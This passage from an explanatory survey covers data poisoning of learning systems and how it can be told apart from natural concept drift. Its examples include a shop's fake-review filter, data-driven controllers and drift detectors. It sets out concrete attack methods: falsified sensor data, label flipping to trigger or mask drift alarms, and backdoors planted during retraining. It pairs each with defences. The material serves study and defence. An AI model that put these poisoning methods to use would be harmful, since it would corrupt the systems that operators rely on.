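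The simplest example reverses the sign of every reading. If the recording comes from the earlier system $x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k$, the altered version fits $x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k - u_k$ exactly as well as the true recording fits the true system. An engineer who trusts the altered recording might choose $u_k = 0.8\,x_k$, which would shrink the apparent system's state to 40 per cent of its value at every step but double the real system's state.

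Tsuboi and colleagues consider all attacks that multiply the state by a matrix and add an offset, both of which can change at each step. They prove that such an attack can preserve the score for all possible data only if it uses the same matrix at every step and no offset. The matrix must also preserve the shape of the noise and turn every model the defender considers possible into another model the defender considers possible. Varying such an attack over time therefore brings no benefit, and a batch attacker could apply the same matrix to the stored recording and be equally hard to detect. The theorem doesn't cover attacks that react to earlier readings in more complicated ways.

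They tested the attack on a simulated suspension system with a recording of 15 steps. An unattacked controller multiplied deviations by at most 0.924 per step in the long run, so they died out. The other figures are:

| Attack | Long-run growth factor per step | Anomaly score | Size of the change to the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score-preserving | 2.674 | Practically 0 | 23.2 |
| Score-preserving, with a penalty on large changes | 0.990 | Practically 0 | 9.0 |
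| Earlier method, large changes | 1.234 | 22,100 | 21.4 |
| Earlier method, small changes | 1.143 | 3,010 | 1.5 |

The earlier method makes the system unstable with a change less than a tenth the size of the score-preserving one, but the detector would catch it. The simulated recording contained no noise, which slightly exaggerates the difference in scores. With noise of the size the detector expects, an unaltered recording of this length would score about 36, still far below 3,010.

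The guarantee also depends on the defender knowing nothing about how the inputs affect the system. An engineer who knows that pressing the accelerator makes a car go faster would notice the reversed signs at once. The attacker knows the true system, the detector and the method used to design the controller.

### When the data can't reveal the attack

Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, prove a more general limit. In their setting, the data has already been recorded and stored, the attacker can rewrite some sensors' files, and the defender knows which files were unprotected but not which ones the attacker changed.

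The proof constructs two plants that produce identical files. In the first, one sensor measures temperature, a second measures pressure, and nobody alters anything. In the other, the second sensor's true reading is pressure plus temperature, and the attacker subtracts the temperature from that sensor's file. Any detector that uses only the files must therefore output the same result for both plants. Limiting the attacker to one sensor doesn't prevent this. Unprotected files therefore can't improve any worst-case guarantee about the controller, so a designer who wants such a guarantee may as well ignore them.

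The result is about certainty. A defender who knows roughly how the plant's sensors work can rule out the second plant and catch the attack. For the running mean, the equivalent is knowing the clean mean.

This is a batch attack, so sequential attacks aren't the only ones that can be undetectable. Continued operation even works against the attacker here. Shinohara and colleagues first run the plant using only the protected data, adding small random inputs. If the protected sensors give enough information about the plant's state and the new measurements are clean, the controller can learn how the unprotected readings depend on the protected ones. It can then reconstruct almost all of the original files and find the changes. With one input and a window of four past steps, 15 steps of operation are enough because the model has no noise. An attacker who could also falsify the new measurements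 might prevent this, but Shinohara and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Comparing the two at the same budget

None of the experiments described so far, on network traffic, online classifiers or deep networks, compares one-shot and sequential attackers with the same learner, knowledge, limits and budget.

The centroid formulas allow a theoretical comparison, which Kloft and Laskov don't make. Suppose each attacker controls the same share $\nu$ of the data and must stay within the accepted region. The batch attacker moves the centroid by $\nu$ radii. The sequential attacker can eventually move it by $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, because the region follows the centroid. At a share of 5 per cent, the sequential attacker moves the centroid 5 per cent further than the batch attacker, and at 15 per cent, 18 per cent further. The hardest of the 20 web attacks would require control of 17.9 per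 cent of a batch or 15.2 per cent of a stream.

The result changes if the budget is a number of points rather than a share. With a memory of 1,000 points, a batch attacker needs 150 to move the centroid by 0.15 radii. A sequential attacker who supplies 15 per cent of the traffic needs about 335 to move it as far, because honest points keep pulling the centroid back. Sending 150 points in an unbroken run would also be enough, but a gradual attacker is trying to avoid a sudden run of extreme points.

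## How can poisoning be told apart from natural drift?

The gradual attacks in the previous section escaped detection because the defender's standard of comparison moved with the data. A fixed standard would catch them, but data also change when nobody is attacking, which researchers call *concept drift*. In the shop, new products arrive, customers start to write differently, and sellers of fake reviews switch from day-old accounts to older ones they have bought. The filter has to adapt to these changes to stay accurate, but adapting can also let the kettle seller mislead it.

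Lowering the running mean's learning rate reduces the effect of poisoning but also slows the mean's response to natural drift. With a rate of 0.01, the mean lags 100 numbers behind a steady trend in honest data, and an attacker who adds 1 to each of 20 numbers in a row moves it by 0.18. Cutting the rate to 0.001 reduces the attacker's effect to 0.02 but increases the lag to 1,000 numbers. *METANOIA* (2025) describes an intrusion detector that keeps learning to cope with drift, and acknowledges that the detector's replay of old data makes it more sensitive to poisoning.

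Attackers can cause drift without poisoning the data. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) studies the drift they cause as they learn to evade the deployed classifier. The shop's filter should learn from this drift, because a fake review from an old account is a true example of what fakes now look like. Poison, by contrast, misleads the filter about which reviews are fake. The operator therefore needs to know whether the new examples are accurate, which is harder to establish than whether the data have changed.

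### How a drift detector works, and how to fool it

Many drift detectors monitor the learner's error rate. The classic one, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), tracks the share $p_t$ of examples misclassified so far and its standard error $s_t = \sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)/t}$. It stores the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the moment when their sum was lowest, and has two alarm levels:

$$\text{warning: } p_t + s_t \ge p_{\min} + 2s_{\min} \qquad\qquad \text{drift: } p_t + s_t \ge p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$$

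As Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) explain in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, the system starts saving recent examples and training a new classifier on them when it receives a warning. It replaces the old classifier with the new one when it receives the drift signal.

Suppose the shop's filter has misclassified 10 per cent of its first 1,000 reviews. The kettle seller's helpers then put false labels on reviews that the filter classifies correctly, so each one counts as an error. The formulas then give a warning after 11 such reviews in a row and a drift signal after 21. The shop would then replace a filter trained on 1,000 reviews with one trained on 11, all with false labels. If only one review in ten has a false label, the drift signal takes about 275 reviews, and the new filter learns from about 155, most of them honestly labelled.

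An attacker might instead want to hide a real change. If fake reviewers change tactics and the filter's error rate doubles to 20 per cent, the attacker can bring the measured rate back down by adding reviews that are easy to classify. Keeping it at 10 per cent would take as many easy reviews as ordinary ones, which is probably too many for the kettle seller. An attacker can also submit examples that contradict the real change while it is happening, as Korycki and Krawczyk describe. The learner then receives two opposite patterns and adapts slowly or not at all.

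Other detectors compare the distribution of recent data with that of older data, often without needing labels. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that data can drift without triggering commonly used detectors. For example, suppose a detector compares the last 1,000 reviews with the 1,000 before them, and the stream alternates between 500 kettle reviews and 500 toaster reviews. Both windows always contain the same mixture, so the detector finds no difference even though the data keep changing.

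An attack on a classifier doesn't necessarily fool the detector that monitors it. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors, because the detectors have a different purpose and use different techniques. An attacker who wants to avoid an alarm may have to plan for both the classifier and the detector.

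### False alarms without an attacker

Drift detectors are unreliable even when nobody is trying to fool them. A detector that runs once a day with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has a 79 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm in 30 days, if the days are independent. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring with five common detectors on census data. The population stability index, which compares how the data fall into bins, often raised false alarms on batches of fewer than about 200 examples. The other statistical tests were more consistent on small batches but persistently raised a moderate number of false alarms at every batch size. According to the study, engineers start to ignore or switch off detectors that raise too many alarms.

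*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) measures the trade-off between false alarms and missed corruption. The researchers first set the detectors' thresholds on data shuffled to remove any natural drift. On two real streams in their original order, those thresholds gave false-alarm rates of 68 to 99 per cent. Setting the thresholds on data in the original order removed the false alarms, but the detectors then had almost no power to find the corruption that the researchers had added.

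Most benchmarks contain no attacks, so their published detection rates don't measure how well a detector tells poisoning from drift. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm as a true detection if it comes within a set period after a known drift, and as a false alarm otherwise. An alarm caused by poisoning could therefore count as either, depending on whether the tester had marked the attack as a drift.

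In the experiments of *Online AutoML*, drift alarms were a poor guide to poisoning. No alarm coincided with an example whose label the attacker had flipped. When the attacker added noise to 40 per cent of the examples, for one classifier one of 24 alarms coincided with an altered example. If the noise was spread evenly over the stream, about ten would have matched by chance. Matching alarms to single examples is a strict test, though, because this detector responds to the spacing of errors and may raise an alarm well after the examples that caused it.

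### A drift detector built to resist poison

Korycki and Krawczyk designed a detector to respond to real drift but not to poison. They distinguish two kinds of attack. An *instance-based* attack scatters separate false examples through the stream. Korycki and Krawczyk expect this to slow adaptation without causing a false alarm, although the DDM calculation above suggests that enough scattered false labels can cause one. A *concept-based* attack adds groups of similar examples that form a believable new pattern, which makes them hard to remove as outliers.

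Their detector is a *restricted Boltzmann machine*, a small neural network that learns to compress examples and reconstruct them. For an example with features $x_i$ and label indicators $y_k$, the reconstruction error is

$$R = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \tilde x_i)^2 + \sum_k (y_k - \tilde y_k)^2}$$

where $\tilde x_i$ and $\tilde y_k$ are the reconstructed values. The error rises when new data don't fit the patterns that the network has learned. The detector averages it over batches of 25 to 100 examples, fits a straight line to the recent averages, and tests whether the earlier trend helps to predict the next one. If it doesn't, the detector signals drift.

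Since the detector itself learns from the stream, it needs protection from poison too. Korycki and Krawczyk change its training in two ways. The first scales down the influence of examples with extreme losses:

$$w_{ij} \leftarrow w_{ij} + \eta\,(\theta_i\, a_{ij} - b_{ij})$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight between input $i$ and hidden unit $j$. The average product of their values is $a_{ij}$ on the actual data and $b_{ij}$ on the reconstructed data, and $\theta_i$ is the factor that limits extreme examples. The other change adds a noise model and a gate for each input, and the gate switches the input off when it appears corrupted.

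They tested the detector on 12 streams of 1 to 9.6 million examples, alongside five standard detectors, all paired with the same kind of decision tree. The instance-based attack gave 5 to 25 per cent of examples a random wrong label. The concept-based attack added 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 examples each. The table shows robustness scores averaged over the 12 streams for three of the detectors, where higher is better:

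| Detector | Scattered false labels | Added groups | Added groups, few labels available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDDM (spacing between errors) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| WSTD (rank test on two windows) | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Robust Boltzmann machine | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The new detector scored highest on every stream. Under the strongest concept-based attacks, classifiers paired with the standard detectors did worse than random guessing. Limiting extreme examples helped more against scattered false labels, and the noise model helped more against added groups. With neither change, the network did little better than the standard detectors.

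The ranking is more trustworthy than the scores. Korycki and Krawczyk define their score as the share of accuracy lost, which would make higher values worse. The printed formula also divides by the number of attack levels twice, so the score could never exceed 0.2, but the tables contain values up to 0.95. The figures here are from the 2020 preprint. *Correction* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2024) is a two-page amendment to the journal version.

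The experiments also measure the classifier's performance, not how often the detector confused poison with real drift. The attacks were crude, since random wrong labels are closer to ordinary noise than to a planned attack, and the added groups made up at most 2.5 per cent of any stream. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that poison is usually a small part of the stream, whereas real drift becomes more common over time. A kettle seller who keeps attacking would violate that assumption, as would a real fashion that lasts for only 250 reviews.

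### Filters based on clean data

An operator can also decide in advance which examples the learner may use. Wang and colleagues analysed four such defences for online logistic regression. Each update adds a positive multiple of $y\,x$ to the weights, so an attacker can move the model only in directions formed by combining the $y\,x$ vectors of permitted examples.

Limiting the length of $x$ doesn't rule out any direction in which the attacker might push the classifier, so the simple attack described earlier always works despite the limit. Having someone trustworthy label every example rules out some directions. If the correct labels follow a straight boundary, the attacker can't reverse the classifier but can still push it in half of all directions. For example, a seller could submit correctly labelled reviews that teach the filter to rely on irrelevant signals.

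The other two defences start from a clean set of examples and calculate the average of each class, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. The *centroid* filter rejects any example too far from the average of its class. The *slab* filter measures distance only along the line between the two averages, and accepts an example if

$$\big|\beta^\top (x - \mu_y)\big| \le \tau, \qquad \beta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

Suppose the shop uses one signal, which averages +2 for fake reviews and −2 for genuine ones, and the filter accepts any review whose signal is less than 2 from its class average. Every accepted fake review then has a positive signal, and every accepted genuine one has a negative signal. Each accepted review raises the weight on the signal, so an attacker can't lower it. If the filter instead accepts signals up to 3 from the average, a review with a signal of −1 can pass as fake, and the attack becomes possible.

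The outcome depends on details, such as which training examples the filter accepts, in settings between those where the simple attack quickly succeeds and those where no attack can. Suppose an attacker wants to raise a weight from 0.5 to 1. One training example of length 1.63 is enough. If the filter accepts only examples of length 10, the attacker needs at least 8, and if it accepts only those of length 20, at least 551. These longer examples are less useful because the model already classifies them with great confidence and hardly learns from them.

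Wang and colleagues tested the norm, centroid and slab filters on tumour measurements, film reviews, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The slab filter was the strongest and could block attacks while accepting 70 to 80 per cent of clean examples. When the attacker supplied 10 per cent of the stream, the learner usually made the fewest errors with a filter that accepted 70 or 90 per cent of clean examples. Stricter filters discarded too many of the clean examples the learner needed. On the film reviews, the centroid filter was no better than the norm filter, and with weak filters the attacker could cause more than one error per example it supplied.

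Their theory helps to explain why the film reviews were so vulnerable. Suppose an attacker adds one false example for every ten clean ones. With one feature, the attacker can cause errors on at most 10 per cent of the clean examples. With 10,000 features, where each clean example reveals only one weight, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. In this larger problem, a clean example raises the sum of the weights by at most 0.52, while a false one can lower 1,000 weights at once and reduce the sum by at least 15.8.

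The centroid and slab filters also need clean data that the attacker can't alter. Wang and colleagues used 100 examples for the tumour data, 1,000 for each image task and 5,000 for the film reviews, and didn't look for the smallest number that would work.

These tests drew all clean examples from a fixed distribution, so they did not measure the most important drawback of filtering under drift. If fake reviews in the shop really did start to have a negative signal, a slab filter based on last year's averages would reject the examples that could correct the classifier. Recalculating the averages from recent reviews would restore the learner's ability to adapt, but it would also let the attacker shift those averages.

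### Why the stream alone can't settle it

Suppose fake reviewers have moved to older accounts, so the correct weight on "account less than a day old" falls from 1 to 0. Now suppose instead that nothing has changed, but the kettle seller submits reviews and labels that produce exactly the same stream. A detector that uses only the stream will raise an alarm with the same probability in both cases. If it catches 95 per cent of these attacks, it also raises a false alarm for 95 per cent of the real changes they imitate.

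The learner has the same problem, because it ends with the same distribution of weights in both worlds. Any weight's distances from 0 and from 1 add up to at least 1, so the learner's average error must be at least 0.5 in one of the worlds, whatever update rule the shop uses. The proof about falsified sensor files in the previous section uses the same kind of argument.

If the poisoned stream and the naturally drifting one are similar but not identical, a detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the *total variation distance* between them, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two streams. An attacker can therefore make poisoning harder to detect by keeping this distance small.

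Knowing how much of the stream an attacker could control also helps. Someone who controls 10 per cent of it can't imitate a change that affects every review, but can imitate the arrival of a new product that accounts for 10 per cent of reviews. Telling whether a change of that size is poisoning or drift requires information from outside the stream.

### Evidence from outside the stream

The most direct way to tell is for the shop to test the old filter and the updated one on recent reviews it has checked itself, before choosing between them. If the updated filter does better, the change it learned from was probably real. The reviews have to be recent, because a filter that had correctly adapted to new kinds of fakes might score worse on last January's reviews.

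Checking reviews takes time and money. The shop needs about 250 checked reviews to detect a fall in accuracy from 90 to 85 per cent four times out of five, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. It needs nearly 1,500 to detect a fall to 88 per cent equally reliably. If the shop waits for these results before every update, the filter can adapt only as fast as the staff can check reviews.

Such a test can also miss an attack that affects only a few inputs. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, by Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, describes attackers who plant a backdoor when operators retrain an intrusion detector to keep up with drift. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by altering as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean inputs, in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion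 Detection*. To detect poisoning, they compare the model's behaviour with that of a *distilled* baseline, a second model trained to imitate another model's outputs.

Records of where each example came from, known as *provenance*, let the shop compare sources. It could train one filter on reviews from confirmed buyers and another on the rest. An attacker would have to control both sources to make both filters change in the same way. If each filter gets half the reviews and the learning rate stays the same, both take twice as long to adapt as a single filter trained on all the reviews.

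A difference between sources doesn't prove an attack. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) looks for participants in federated learning whose data have shifted, and notes that labelling errors or innocent changes can cause the same shift as an attack. Hospitals that use different scanners, for example, may produce very different images.

Automatic rules for excluding suspicious sources can also exclude honest ones. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) tests each participant's model on synthetic data. One version of its method flags every model whose loss is at or above the median, which is always about half of them. If 10 of 100 participants are malicious and the rule catches them all, it also flags 40 of the 90 honest ones. The other version, which the study found more precise, groups similar models and flags the outliers.

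*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) flags participants whose reported losses suddenly depart from their earlier trend and gives them less weight for several rounds. In its test, the malicious participant falsified its reported loss, which produced obvious spikes. A hospital that had just bought a new scanner could also produce a spike, and the system would then learn less from the new scanner's data.

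The shop can also slow the effect of new data or make it reversible. The table gives calculations for the running mean with a learning rate of 0.01, where the attacker again adds 1 to each of 20 numbers:

| Safeguard | Lag behind a steady honest trend | Largest effect of the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 numbers | 0.18 |
| Delay every update by 500 numbers | 600 numbers | 0.18, or 0 if the shop finds the false numbers in time |
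| Use the average of the last 200 models | 200 numbers | 0.09 |
| Return to the model from 500 numbers ago | 600 numbers at first; half the added lag is gone after 69 more | 0.18 until the shop notices, then 0 if the attack began after the saved model |

Averaging, unlike delay and rollback, weakens an attack that nobody has noticed, but only if the attack is short. If the attacker adds the same amount to every number indefinitely, the average of the models moves just as far as a single model would. Delay and rollback help only if the shop learns something new in the meantime, such as that the accounts behind a set of reviews belong to one person. If the shop never investigates its reviews, a delay would make it adapt more slowly, but it would still learn everything the kettle seller wanted it to.
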